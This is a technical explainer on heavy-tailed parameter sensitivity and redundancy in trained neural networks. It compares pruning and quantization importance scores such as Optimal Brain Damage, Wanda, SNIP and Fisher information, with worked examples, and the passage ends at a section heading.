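# Heavy-tailed parameter sensitivity and the redundancy of trained neural networks

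## What it means for a weight to matter and for a network to be redundant

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Most parameters are weights, each of which sets how strongly one unit of the network influences another. The rest are biases and normalisation constants, which shift and rescale values. Large language models have billions of weights. When researchers estimate how much each weight influences what a trained network does, they usually find that a small share of the weights accounts for much of the total influence and a large share accounts for very little. This unevenness is called heavy-tailed parameter sensitivity, and it affects which weights an engineer can delete, or store with fewer bits, to save memory. People also cite it as evidence that networks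 are overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than they need to fit their training data.

### One unit, worked through

A network computes in layers. Each unit takes the activations of the layer before it (an activation is the value a unit passes on for a given input), multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the products. It then applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. Take a unit with three incoming weights, A, B and C, and one particular input:

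| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Activation | 4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Product | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Share of the sum (2.3) | 87% | 9% | 4% |

B is the largest weight but supplies less than a tenth of the sum, because the activation it multiplies is small. On another input, with activations 0, 1 and 1, the products are 0, 2 and 0.1, and B supplies 95 per cent. So a weight's importance depends on which inputs one tries. Researchers compute their scores on a small sample of inputs called the calibration set. In *Data-Dependent Coresets for Compressing Neural Networks with Applications to Generalization Bounds* (2018), Baykal, Liebenwein and colleagues scored each weight by the largest share it supplies on any input in this set, handling positive and negative weights separately. They called this score the weight's empirical sensitivity. With these two inputs as the calibration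 set, A scores 0.87, B 0.95 and C 0.05.

A weight's share of one unit's sum describes only that unit. To tell whether the whole network gets worse, we need the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Suppose this unit is the network's output, the right answer for the first input is 2, and the loss is half the squared error, which comes to 0.045. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Here each entry is the error times the activation, which gives 1.2 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.3 for C. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which give its curvature. Its diagonal entries here are the squared activations (16, 0.01 and 1), and its off-diagonal entries are products of two activations, such as 4 for A and C.

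Setting A to zero raises the loss by 1.4: the slope contributes −0.6 and the curvature +2. Setting C to zero lowers the loss by 0.025, since the unit was overshooting. Setting both to zero raises the loss by 1.575, which is 0.2 more than the sum of the separate changes, so the effects of deleting weights do not simply add, even in a unit with three weights. The extra 0.2 comes from the off-diagonal entry for A and C.

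Fisher information measures how much the network's output distribution changes when the weights change. It treats the output as a probability distribution over answers. For squared error, as *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) explains, this is a normal distribution with variance 1 centred on the output, here 2.3. One draws answers from the distribution, takes the gradient of the log-likelihood for each, and averages the products of every pair of gradient entries. In this example the result equals the Hessian, so A again gets 16. Many people use the real answers from the data instead, which gives the "empirical Fisher", and A then gets 1.2 squared, or 1.44. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) warns that this substitution can lead to very different behaviour in optimisation. A "Fisher score" may refer to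 either version, so it is worth checking which one was used.

### Sensitivity and redundancy

A sensitivity score estimates how much a layer's output, or the loss, changes when one weight alone is changed or removed. A network is redundant to the extent that someone can remove weights, store them at lower precision or predict them from other weights while keeping the network's behaviour. A list of low scores does not establish redundancy, because redundancy is a property of sets of weights.

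Suppose a network contains two identical units. Each outputs 1 when a picture shows a cat, and the network answers "cat" when their total exceeds 0.5. Deleting either unit alone changes none of the answers, so each unit, and each weight leading out of it, has a removal score of zero. If both are deleted, the network never answers "cat". Only one of the two units is redundant, but removing every unit with a score of zero would remove both.

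A unit with a high score can also be removable. If the next layer needs the two copies to add up to exactly 2, deleting one halves the total and causes a large error, so both copies score high. But we can still remove one if we double the other's outgoing weight. *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks* (2015) merges two units with equal incoming weights by keeping one and giving it the sum of both outgoing weights. *What Matters In The Structured Pruning of Generative Language Models?* (2023) distinguishes two properties, either of which a unit can have without the other. A unit is salient if its output multiplied by its gradient is large on average, and unique if no linear combination of the other units reproduces its output.

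Constructed examples also show that a unit's importance and its redundancy are different properties. *Frivolous Units* (2019) describes ways to double the width of a network without changing its function. One is to duplicate the units of a layer, which makes them redundant. Another is to add units whose activity is unrelated to everything else in the layer and give them outgoing weights of zero. These added units can be deleted, but they duplicate nothing. In an example from *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018), the class is the exclusive-or of two units, so it is "yes" when exactly one of them is on. The two units together determine the class completely, but either one alone carries no information about it, so a measure that scores units one at a time gives both an importance of zero.

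In a real network, a weight's score also shifts as its neighbours change. Li, Chou and colleagues (2026) note in *ScaleBITS* that when language models are stored at very low precision, the harm from altering one group of weights depends on earlier changes to the others, so scores from the unaltered model can become inaccurate.

When the joint effect of switching off several features is smaller than the sum of their single effects, the features may be redundant, or they may be connected in series. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) switched off internal features (not weights) in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. The joint effect was 0.74 of the summed single effects for pairs and 0.59 for triples, and the paper interprets the shortfall as a sign of redundancy. Two features in series, where one feeds the other, would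 also produce a shortfall, because once one is off, switching off the other does no further harm. The spare copy in the cat example gives the opposite pattern, with a joint effect far above the sum.

A claim that a set of weights is redundant is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the remaining weights could adapt after the set was removed. Keeping them frozen makes the test harder. *Capacity allocation analysis of neural networks* (2019) allows adaptation when it conjectures that, for a jointly redundant set of parameters, one could fix the set at almost any values and recover the best model by adapting the others.

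### What "heavy-tailed" means

Adult human heights cluster around a typical value. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives 272 cm for the tallest man on record and 57 cm for the shortest, a ratio of 4.8. In a room with 99 other people of 180 cm, the tallest man would account for about 1.5 per cent of the total height. By contrast, someone who earns 100 million dollars a year would have 95 per cent of the income in a room with 99 people who earn 50,000 each. *The Gompertz-Zipf city size distribution and urban allometry* (2026) recounts that Vilfredo Pareto found a power law among the wealthiest earners, and notes that a mean and a standard deviation describe such quantities poorly.

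A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail falls off more slowly than an exponential. The best-known case is the power law, or Pareto tail, in which the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x to the power minus alpha. If alpha is 2, doubling x cuts the chance to a quarter. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed, is also heavy-tailed. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) point out in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* that people often use "heavy-tailed" and "power law" interchangeably, although in data a lognormal can be impossible to distinguish from a power law.

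A lognormal population's total can be spread almost evenly or concentrated in a few members, depending on sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm. The top 1 per cent holds about 1.3 per cent of the total when sigma is 0.1, close to an equal share, but about 37 per cent when sigma is 2.

### Five things that go by the same name

Researchers use the term for at least five quantities in neural networks, and they often cite results about one to support claims about another.

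"Heavy-tailed" can describe the weight values themselves, with a few weights lying very far from zero. Guionnet and Piccolo (2025), in *Global law of conjugate kernel random matrices with heavy-tailed weights*, analyze two-layer networks mathematically, assuming that their random weights have such a distribution. But according to Hodgkinson and colleagues, the individual entries in the trained weight matrices of modern networks are not heavy-tailed.

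The spectra of trained weight matrices are heavy-tailed. A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others. Its singular values are the stretching factors, and their squares are the eigenvalues that this literature usually plots. Much of the theory with "heavy-tailed" in its title is about these spectra. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026), for example, computes a statistic from the spectrum of a network's final layer and finds that it tracks accuracy across image classifiers and language models, without access to the training data. The finding concerns directions in a matrix and does not rank single weights, whose sizes can be distributed very differently from the singular values. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with 0.01 in every position has only one non-zero singular value, 10. A matrix of the same size with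 ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has 1,000 equal singular values, although 99.9 per cent of its entries are zero.

Gradient noise is the error from estimating the gradient at each training step from a small random batch of examples instead of the full data. If this error is heavy-tailed, an occasional step is far larger than usual. The distribution is over training steps, so it can't show which weights of the finished network matter.

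Activations are heavy-tailed if a few units pass on values much larger than the rest. This has a direct connection with sensitivity, because the gradient for a weight is the gradient at the layer's output times the activation that the weight multiplies, as Li and colleagues use in their analysis. One very large activation therefore raises the score of every weight attached to it, and a layer whose weights are all the same size can still have very uneven scores. (The evidence on activations that Hodgkinson and colleagues collect concerns the spectra of activation matrices, which is a different matter again.)

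Heavy-tailed parameter sensitivity refers only to the distribution of sensitivity scores, one per weight, and how much of their total comes from the highest few. Evidence about weight values, spectra, gradient noise or activations may help explain that distribution, but it can't replace measuring the scores directly.

### Two early experiments

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla scored the parameters of a network that recognised handwritten zip-code digits and deleted the lowest scorers. The network had about 100,000 connections, but many shared a value, so only 2,578 parameters were free to vary. The same scores had already helped them reduce an earlier design with 10,000 parameters. They trained the network on about 9,300 examples, then used the diagonal of the Hessian to estimate how much deleting each parameter would raise the loss. The predicted and actual rises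 agreed for up to about 800 deletions, or some 30 per cent of the parameters. Beyond that the predictions were less accurate, in part because the method ignores the off-diagonal terms, which matter more as more parameters are deleted. With retraining, they could delete up to 1,500 parameters, about 60 per cent, and performance on both training and test data stayed almost the same. Deleting the smallest weights first did clearly worse, and random deletion did so badly that its curve would not fit on the same plot. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced a successor called Optimal Brain Surgeon, criticised the diagonal approximation and warned that small weights can be necessary for low error. The 60 per cent figure comes from a network that is old and tiny by current standards. Because it depends on retraining, it is better evidence of redundancy than of low sensitivity.

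Denil, Shakibi and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning*, asked how many of its weights a network has to learn. In networks trained on images, the weights that connect a first-layer unit to neighbouring pixels tend to vary smoothly, so a few of them suffice to interpolate the others. Denil and colleagues fixed the interpolation rule in advance, trained only a subset of the weights, and used the rule to fill in the rest. In their best case they predicted more than 95 per cent of a network's weights with no drop in accuracy. A referee for NIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, observed in a published report that the very large savings came on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, and that at least 40 per cent of the weights seemed necessary on the photographs of CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015), in *The Loss Surfaces of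 Multilayer Networks*, still cited "up to 95%" to support a redundancy assumption in their theory of training. *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (2026) describes the experiment more narrowly, as good evidence of redundancy from predictors that depend on the task and carry no general guarantee. Denil and colleagues did not show that 95 per cent of the weights could be zero, because the predicted weights stayed in the network and contributed to every sum. One of their comparison networks on MNIST kept only a random subset of connections, with nothing in place of the others, and it performed substantially worse than the best interpolated versions, especially when the subset was small.

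## Choosing a sensitivity score and computing it

Le Cun and colleagues scored a parameter by how much the loss would rise without it. Baykal and colleagues scored a weight by its share of one unit's sum. Most later scores follow one of these two ideas. All of them are substitutes for deleting each weight in turn, running the calibration set through the network again and recording the change, which takes too long. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) note in *SNIP* that this direct measurement requires m + 1 passes over the data for a network with m weights, or billions for a large language model.

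### Scores for a layer's output

Write a_j(x) for the activation that the weight w_j multiplies on input x. The empirical sensitivity of the weight is

s_j = max over inputs x of w_j a_j(x) / Σ_k w_k a_k(x)

This is a share only if all the products have the same sign. If two weights contribute 10 and −9, the sum is 1 and the first weight's "share" is 1,000 per cent. Baykal and colleagues began with ReLU networks, whose activations are never negative because ReLU units replace negative sums with zero. They therefore only had to split the weights into positive and negative groups and compute shares within each. *SiPPing Neural Networks* (Baykal, Liebenwein and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to other networks by also splitting the activations by sign, which gives four groups.

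Splitting hides cancellation between the groups. In the example, each weight is alone in its group and scores 1, but a 10 per cent error in the first contribution would double the unit's output. The original method therefore also divides the sum of the absolute products by the absolute value of their sum, which gives a ratio of 19 here. The larger this ratio, the more precisely each group has to be preserved.

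Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a simpler score called Wanda, short for "weights and activations". It is the absolute value of the weight times the norm of its input, where the norm is the square root of the sum of squares over all the tokens (pieces of text) in a calibration set of 128 text sequences. They included the input because Dettmers and colleagues had found that in language models above about six billion parameters, a few internal features grow to about 100 times the usual size. A tiny weight on such a feature can contribute more than a large weight elsewhere.

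Suppose one unit has four incoming weights, and consider a single input:

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Input size | 0.05 | 0.5 | 4 | 30 |
| Product (Wanda score) | 0.045 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Share of total weight size | 63% | 28% | 7% | 1% |
| Share of total product | 4% | 16% | 32% | 48% |
| Share of total squared product | 0.4% | 7% | 28% | 64% |
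| Share of total squared input | under 0.01% | 0.03% | 2% | 98% |

Ranking the weights by product exactly reverses their ranking by size. Deleting P, the largest weight, changes the sum by 0.045, while deleting S, the smallest, changes it by 0.6.

The last four rows matter for measuring how unevenly influence is spread, because S's share of the total ranges from 1 to 98 per cent depending on the score. The squared input in the last row would be the Fisher score if this unit were the network's output and the loss were squared error. Even squaring a score, which doesn't change the ranking, raises S's share from 48 to 64 per cent. This doesn't matter when deleting the lowest half of the weights, because only the ranking counts. But squaring doubles the sigma of a lognormal distribution and halves the alpha of a power law, so two people who measure the same network, one with the Wanda score and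 the other with its square, can report quite different tails.

Tartaglione, Lepsøy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks via Sensitivity-Driven Regularization*, measured sensitivity at the network's final outputs rather than at a layer's. Their score is Σ_k α_k |∂y_k/∂w|, which adds up how fast each output y_k changes with the weight w, scaled by a coefficient α_k. If every output gets the same coefficient, the score needs no labels. For classification they also tried a version that counts only the output for the correct class. The score leaves out the size of the weight, so it describes the effect of changing the weight slightly, not of deleting it. Their method takes size into account separately, by pushing weights with low scores towards zero during training and deleting those whose size falls below a threshold.

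Two years later the same group replaced the output derivative with the absolute gradient of the loss, |∂L/∂w|, in *LOss-Based SensiTivity rEgulaRization* (Tartaglione, Bragagnolo and colleagues, 2020). They chose it because training already computes this gradient, so the score takes almost no extra computation, and because it tracks the network's error and not merely its output. For the usual classification loss, the absolute loss gradient never exceeds the sum of the absolute output derivatives, so a weight that hardly moves the outputs also has a small loss gradient. The converse doesn't hold, because near the end of training the loss gradient is close to zero for most weights, including many on which the outputs depend heavily.

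### Scores for the loss

Suppose we change the weights by a small vector δ. If g is the gradient and H the Hessian, the loss changes by approximately

g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Deleting a single weight w_k sets its entry of δ to −w_k and the others to zero, so the loss changes by approximately −g_k w_k + ½ H_kk w_k². The common loss-based scores each keep a different part of this expression.

SNIP keeps the first part. Lee and colleagues multiply each weight by a variable c, which is 1 if the connection is present and 0 if it is absent, and differentiate the loss with respect to c at c = 1. By the chain rule, this derivative is the weight times its gradient. One forward and one backward pass compute it for every weight. Lee and colleagues then take the absolute values and divide each by their total, so that the scores sum to 1.

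SNIP is designed for networks that have not yet been trained, and its experiments on digits and small photographs used a batch of only 100 or 128 images. It is less suited to trained networks. At a minimum of the loss, the average gradient is zero for every weight, so every score is zero too. Away from a minimum, the slope at w can be a poor guide to how the loss changes as the weight moves from w to zero. In the three-weight unit of the opening section, the slope alone predicts that deleting weight A lowers the loss by 0.6, but the loss rises by 1.4.

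Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, apply nearly the same quantity to trained language models but keep the sign. Their score, −w ∂L/∂w, is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise if the weight were deleted. A large negative score means that removing the weight should lower the loss, if the estimate holds for a change that large. They use the most positive and most negative scores as well as the absolute value.

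Le Cun and colleagues instead dropped the gradient term, assuming that training had reached a minimum. They also assumed that the loss is nearly quadratic and that the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian can be ignored, which leaves the Optimal Brain Damage score, H_kk w_k²/2. The full Hessian of their 2,600-parameter network has about 6.5 million entries, but the diagonal takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. This is because, for one input, a connection's second derivative is the squared activation of the sending unit times the curvature of the loss with respect to the receiving unit's summed input. A backward pass through the layers computes these curvatures.

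The Optimal Brain Surgeon score answers a different question, namely how much the loss rises if the other weights may adjust after the deletion. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* derives it by minimising ½ δᵀHδ under the condition that the entry for the deleted weight w_q equals −w_q. Introducing a Lagrange multiplier λ for this condition gives Hδ = −λe_q, where e_q is a vector with 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. Solving for δ and choosing λ to satisfy the condition gives

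δ = −w_q H⁻¹e_q / (H⁻¹)_qq, with a rise in loss of w_q² / (2(H⁻¹)_qq)

The first expression says how to change the surviving weights and the second is the score.

If two weights both equal 1 and their Hessian has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it, as would happen with strongly correlated inputs, Optimal Brain Damage gives each weight a score of 0.5. The diagonal entries of the inverse Hessian are 1/0.19, or about 5.3, so Optimal Brain Surgeon gives each weight only 0.095. When one weight is removed, the accompanying update raises the other from 1 to 1.9, which compensates for most of the removed weight's effect. With the same positive definite Hessian, the Surgeon score can never be larger than the Damage score, because it is the minimum over all adjustments to the other weights, including no adjustment. A wide gap between the two scores is a sign that other weights could compensate for the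 removed one.

But both scores estimate the effect of deleting only one weight. In this example, deleting both weights raises the loss by 1.9, while the two Surgeon scores add up to only 0.19 and the two Damage scores to 1.

*Thanos* (Ilin and Richtarik, 2025) gives a formula for the joint score of any set of weights in one row of a weight matrix. It simplifies to ½ uMuᵀ, where u lists the weights to delete and M is the inverse of the block of H⁻¹ for those weights. For a single weight, it reduces to the Surgeon score. Scoring every possible set is impractical, because a row of 4,096 weights contains about 8.4 million pairs and far more sets of three or more. *Thanos* therefore chooses the weights to delete with a simpler score and uses the joint formula only to adjust the remaining weights.

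### How the two families meet

The Wanda score is Optimal Brain Damage applied to a smaller problem, in which the "loss" is the squared error in one unit's weighted sum of inputs, added up over the calibration tokens. If X is the matrix of inputs, with one column per token, then changing the weights by a row vector δ causes an error of δXXᵀδᵀ. The Hessian of this error is 2XXᵀ, whose entry for inputs j and k is twice the sum of their products over the tokens. It is therefore twice the covariance matrix of the inputs, but without subtracting the means or dividing by the number of tokens.

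If we ignore the off-diagonal entries of H, we can invert it by inverting each diagonal entry. The entry for input q is 2‖x_q‖², where ‖x_q‖ is the norm of that input, so the Surgeon score w_q²/(2(H⁻¹)_qq) becomes w_q²‖x_q‖², the square of the Wanda score. Ilin and Richtarik obtain exactly this result. Sun and colleagues also derive it from the score in SparseGPT, a pruning method by Frantar and Alistarh that applies Optimal Brain Surgeon layer by layer. Other conventions for the factors of 2 change the result only by a constant factor.

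The diagonal form is exact when one weight is deleted and the others stay fixed. Deleting w_q changes the unit's sum by w_q x_q on each token, and the squares of these changes add up to w_q²‖x_q‖². The off-diagonal entries matter only when one deletes several weights or adjusts the remaining ones.

The Wanda score doesn't account for how much changes in this unit's sum affect the loss. Le Cun and colleagues' formula does, by multiplying the squared activation by the curvature of the loss with respect to that sum. On any given input, all the weights entering one unit share this curvature. If it varies little from input to input, the Wanda score ranks those weights correctly among themselves, but it can badly misjudge them against weights entering a different unit. This is consistent with how Sun and colleagues use the score, comparing weights only within one output unit and deleting the same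 fraction from each. They chose this because it worked better on language models, and they did not find the same advantage on image classifiers. Pooling Wanda scores from a whole network to study their distribution ignores the curvature, which varies from unit to unit.

The smaller problem also takes far less computation. The original Optimal Brain Surgeon needs the Hessian of the entire network and builds its inverse one training example at a time. This takes a number of operations proportional to the number of examples times the square of the number of weights, which is infeasible for a model with billions of weights. In the smaller problem, all the units in a layer receive the same inputs, so they share one Hessian with as many rows as the layer has inputs. Inverting it takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of inputs, while computing the Wanda scores takes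 a number proportional to the square. Sun and colleagues report that computing their score can be 300 times faster than computing SparseGPT's.

### Rescaling a network without changing it

If a ReLU unit's incoming sum is multiplied by a positive number c, its output is multiplied by c too. Multiplying all the unit's incoming weights and its bias by c, then dividing its outgoing weights by c, therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. This causes problems for several sensitivity scores.

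Consider a chain with one hidden ReLU unit. The input is 1, the incoming weight is 2 and the outgoing weight is 3, so the output is 6. The right answer is 5 and the loss is half the squared error. Setting c to 10 gives:

| | Incoming, before | Outgoing, before | Incoming, after | Outgoing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 3 | 20 | 0.3 |
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 0.3 | 20 |
| Diagonal Fisher information | 9 | 4 | 0.09 | 400 |
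| Weight × gradient | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Weight² × Fisher | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Before the rescaling, the Fisher score of the incoming weight is about twice that of the outgoing weight. Afterwards it is more than 4,000 times smaller than that of the outgoing weight, although the network's output is the same for every input. In general, rescaling by a factor of c divides the gradients of the incoming weights by c and their Fisher scores by c squared, and multiplies those of the outgoing weights by the same factors. Multiplying each gradient by its weight, or each Fisher score by the square of its weight, cancels the change.

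Datta and colleagues prove that a weight times its gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the weight's size, so the product measures how the loss responds to a percentage change in the weight. This explains the cancellation, because rescaling the weight only adds a constant to that logarithm.

The Damage and Surgeon scores are unchanged by the rescaling for the same reason. Lee and colleagues criticise both magnitude and Hessian-based scores for depending on the scale of the weights, but under this rescaling the criticism holds only for magnitude. Empirical sensitivity doesn't change because it is a share. The Wanda scores of the incoming weights all grow by a factor of c, so comparisons within the unit stay the same. The output derivative of Tartaglione and colleagues changes just as the gradient does.

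Large language models often use activation functions other than ReLU, but they allow similar rescalings. For example, one can multiply the gains of a normalisation layer by c and divide the weights applied to its output by c. By choosing a different c for each unit, anyone could make a network's Fisher scores look as uneven as they liked. A heavy tail in raw gradients or Fisher scores therefore partly reflects how training happened to distribute the scale. The raw scores are still the right ones for some purposes. Someone about to add rounding errors of the same absolute size to every weight, for instance, needs to know how the network responds to an absolute change.

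The two sixes in the table are an instance of a theorem from *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020). For ReLU and similar units, the weight-times-gradient products entering a hidden unit have the same sum as those leaving it. In a simple network without biases, every layer then has the same total. If one layer has 10,000 weights and another a million, the average score in the larger layer is a hundred times lower. The theorem applies to signed products, but Tanaka and colleagues found the same pattern for SNIP's absolute scores in an image classifier. A histogram that pools layers of very different sizes will be spread out for this reason alone, so it helps to plot each layer separately before interpreting the pooled histogram.

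### Combining the inputs

A sensitivity score combines a weight's contributions across many inputs into one number, and the method of combining them can change the ranking. Suppose that, over a thousand inputs, one weight supplies 90 per cent of its unit's sum on a single input and nothing on the rest, while another supplies 3 per cent on every input. The first weight ranks higher by maximum share, at 0.9 against 0.03, but lower by mean share, at 0.0009 against 0.03. The root mean square, the kind of average used in the Wanda score, puts them almost level, at 0.028 and 0.03.

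Baykal and colleagues use the maximum because they want a guarantee for inputs outside the calibration set. Under mild assumptions about the data, they show that a weight's share on a new input is very unlikely to exceed a constant times its score. In a convolutional network, which applies one small set of weights at every position in an image, they also take the maximum over positions. Sun and colleagues found that the norm tended to work better for pruning than the sum of absolute values or the maximum.

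Because the score is a maximum over the calibration set, it can only rise as the set grows, so scores from 100 inputs and from 10,000 are not directly comparable. Empirical sensitivity also can't exceed 1, so its distribution can't follow a power law above that value, however concentrated the influence is.

Gradient-based scores also depend on whether the gradients are averaged before or after taking the absolute value or squaring. If a weight's gradient is +1 on one example and −1 on another, SNIP gives it a score of zero because it averages before taking the absolute value. The empirical Fisher gives it a score of 1 because it squares each gradient before averaging. It is therefore a mistake to square the average gradient of a batch and call the result Fisher information.

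### Estimating the Fisher information

The diagonal Fisher information has one entry per weight and is never negative, so people often use it in place of the Hessian diagonal. Multiplying each entry by half the squared weight gives a version of the Optimal Brain Damage score. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* notes that for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, a slight generalisation of its method leads to the Fisher matrix instead of the Hessian.

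For a classifier, one can compute the true Fisher information exactly by going through every possible answer and weighting its squared gradient by the probability that the network gives to it. The empirical version needs only one gradient per example:

F_ii = average over examples (x, y) of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂w_i)²

*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) attributes the argument for this shortcut to Chaudhry and colleagues. The argument is that the true version takes too much computation, and that the two should behave alike in a well-trained network because its predicted probabilities approach the real ones. The paper adds that the shortcut is still common in continual learning, where networks learn one task after another and Fisher scores identify the weights to protect.

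The argument for the shortcut fails when a network fits all its training labels but still gives the wrong answers a small probability. Suppose a network gives one of two answers a probability of 0.99 on each of 100 examples. The derivative of the label's log-probability with respect to the network's final sum is 0.01 in size if the label matches that answer and 0.99 if it doesn't. The true Fisher information about that sum is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. If one of the 100 labels doesn't match, the empirical version also averages 0.0099, but nearly all of it comes from that one example. If all 100 labels match, the empirical version is 0.0001, which is 99 times too small.

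In *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, Ke Sun (2025) measured the errors on six combinations of model and task. He computed the exact diagonal on 8,192 examples, which took 8,192 backward passes for each possible class. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 would need more than 800 million passes for the same number of tokens. For two image classifiers, the empirical Fisher was off by an average of 17 per cent per weight. The average error was 54 times the true value for a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and 57 times for a speech model. These are averages of ratios, so weights with a tiny true value may account for much of them. Still, the sentence model had been trained on its task and one of the two image classifiers had a random final layer, so the argument for the shortcut would have predicted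 a larger error for that classifier than for the sentence model.

One recommended estimator uses a trick by Hutchinson. For every input and every possible answer, it multiplies the log-probability by the square root of the probability, treated as a constant, and by a random sign, +1 or −1. It then adds up the results, computes one gradient of the total, and squares each entry. The square contains the terms that make up the true Fisher information, because each sign times itself is 1. It also contains products of different terms, but their random signs make them average to zero. The estimate is therefore correct on average, and it needs only one backward pass per batch, like the empirical Fisher.

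One such estimate is noisy, with a standard deviation of up to 1.4 times the true value. Using new signs for each batch and averaging the estimates divides the noise by roughly the square root of the number of batches. Over 128 batches, Sun measured average errors between 11 and 22 per cent on the six tasks, and the computation ran at almost the same speed as the empirical Fisher. The more familiar alternative draws one answer per example from the network's predictions, as in the definition in the opening section. It is also correct on average, but it needs a backward pass for every example, and its relative error has no upper limit without assumptions about the data.

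No estimator can make up for a narrow calibration set. The embedding layers of RoBERTa, a language model, store a list of numbers for each word or word fragment. Sun found that many of these weights had a Fisher score of exactly zero because their words never appeared in the sample, although the weights would matter as soon as someone used those words.

### Matching the score to the purpose

For a study of how unevenly influence is spread over a trained network, the squared weight times a Hutchinson estimate of the Fisher information is a reasonable default. It survives rescaling, it does not vanish at the end of training, and it takes into account what happens downstream of each unit. Other purposes call for other scores:

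| Purpose | Score | Main cost | Watch out for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare weights across a trained network | Squared weight × diagonal Hessian or Fisher | About one backward pass per batch | Ignores interactions between weights |
| Delete weights from a large language model without adjusting the rest | Wanda: weight size × input norm | One forward pass | Not comparable between units |
| Delete weights and adjust the survivors | Optimal Brain Surgeon within a layer; joint version in Thanos (2025) | Inverting a matrix for each layer | Single scores understate joint damage |
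| Bound the error in a unit's output, including on rare inputs | Empirical sensitivity | Storing or scanning all activations | Rises with the size of the calibration set |
| Choose connections before training | SNIP: absolute weight × gradient | One forward and one backward pass | Vanishes at a minimum of the loss |
| Find weights in a language model that respond most to a percentage change | Weight-adjusted gradient (2026) | One forward and one backward pass | A slope, so unreliable for large changes |
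| Predict the effect of equal absolute changes to all weights | Diagonal Fisher, by the Hutchinson estimator (2025) | One extra backward pass per batch | Changes under rescaling |
| Shrink unimportant weights during training | Output derivative or loss gradient | Little or none beyond training for the loss gradient | Ignores the size of the weight |

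## Checking that the scores predict real damage

We test sensitivity scores by changing some weights, running the network on the same text before and after, and comparing the actual rise in loss with the predicted one. In a large model, changing one weight usually has too small an effect to measure. If storing a billion weights less precisely raises the loss by 0.1, the average weight contributes 0.0000000001, but a loss near 2.3 stored as a 32-bit floating-point number can only change in steps of about 0.00000024. People therefore change many weights together and compare the measured rise with the total predicted rise.

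A less demanding test checks only how the scores rank the weights. Datta and colleagues deleted about 1,500 weights from LLaMA3.2-3B, or one in two million, choosing those with the most extreme products of weight and gradient. The model's performance fell almost to zero on most of their coding, mathematics and commonsense tests. Deleting the same number of weights chosen by gradient alone or by size alone did far less harm. But the model also collapsed when they deleted the weights with the most negative scores, whose removal should have lowered the loss. The score therefore identifies important weights but doesn't predict the effect of deleting them.

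### Quantizing Llama 3.2 1B

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*, tested the predicted amounts on Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with 16 layers and about a billion weights. They quantized the model by rounding each weight to one of 16 values, which a method called SqueezeLLM picked, so that each weight took only 4 bits to store. They compared the actual rise in loss with the two terms of the local approximation, the slope term g·δ and the curvature term ½δᵀHδ, where δ is now the vector of rounding errors.

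For the whole model, the slope term was 0.00089 and the curvature term was −0.00006. The loss rose by 0.100, more than a hundred times the prediction. Quantizing one layer at a time raised the loss by between 0.0037 and 0.0098, but the approximation predicted a decrease for eight of the 16 layers.

Hu and colleagues concluded that the step from the original weights to the quantized ones is too large for a local approximation. As they took smaller steps along the same line, the slope term came closer to the actual rise in loss.

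Their replacement, the post-quantization integral, follows the whole line. At each point, the slope along the line is the gradient there times δ, and adding up the slopes gives the total rise exactly:

F(w + δ) − F(w) = [∫₀¹ ∇F(w + tδ) dt] · δ

In practice, averaging the gradient over 4 points gave a predicted rise of 0.1042, and averaging over 32 points gave 0.1026. The actual rise was 0.1024 on the data used for this test. The calculation takes about half an hour on an A100 GPU for 100 sequences of text.

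The scores for single weights use absolute values so that positive and negative contributions can't cancel, but this means they no longer add up to an accurate total. The reported averages for different parts of the model are mostly around 0.00000004, which comes to roughly 40 over a billion weights, or 400 times the actual rise. The scores still help to rank weights. Keeping 0.5 per cent of the weights at higher precision, chosen with the help of the integral, lowered the 4-bit model's perplexity on test text from 10.80 to 10.45, whereas keeping a random 0.5 per cent lowered it only to 10.77. Computing the integral also requires a model that has already been quantized, so it can help repair the first quantization but can't guide it.

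### Was the step too large?

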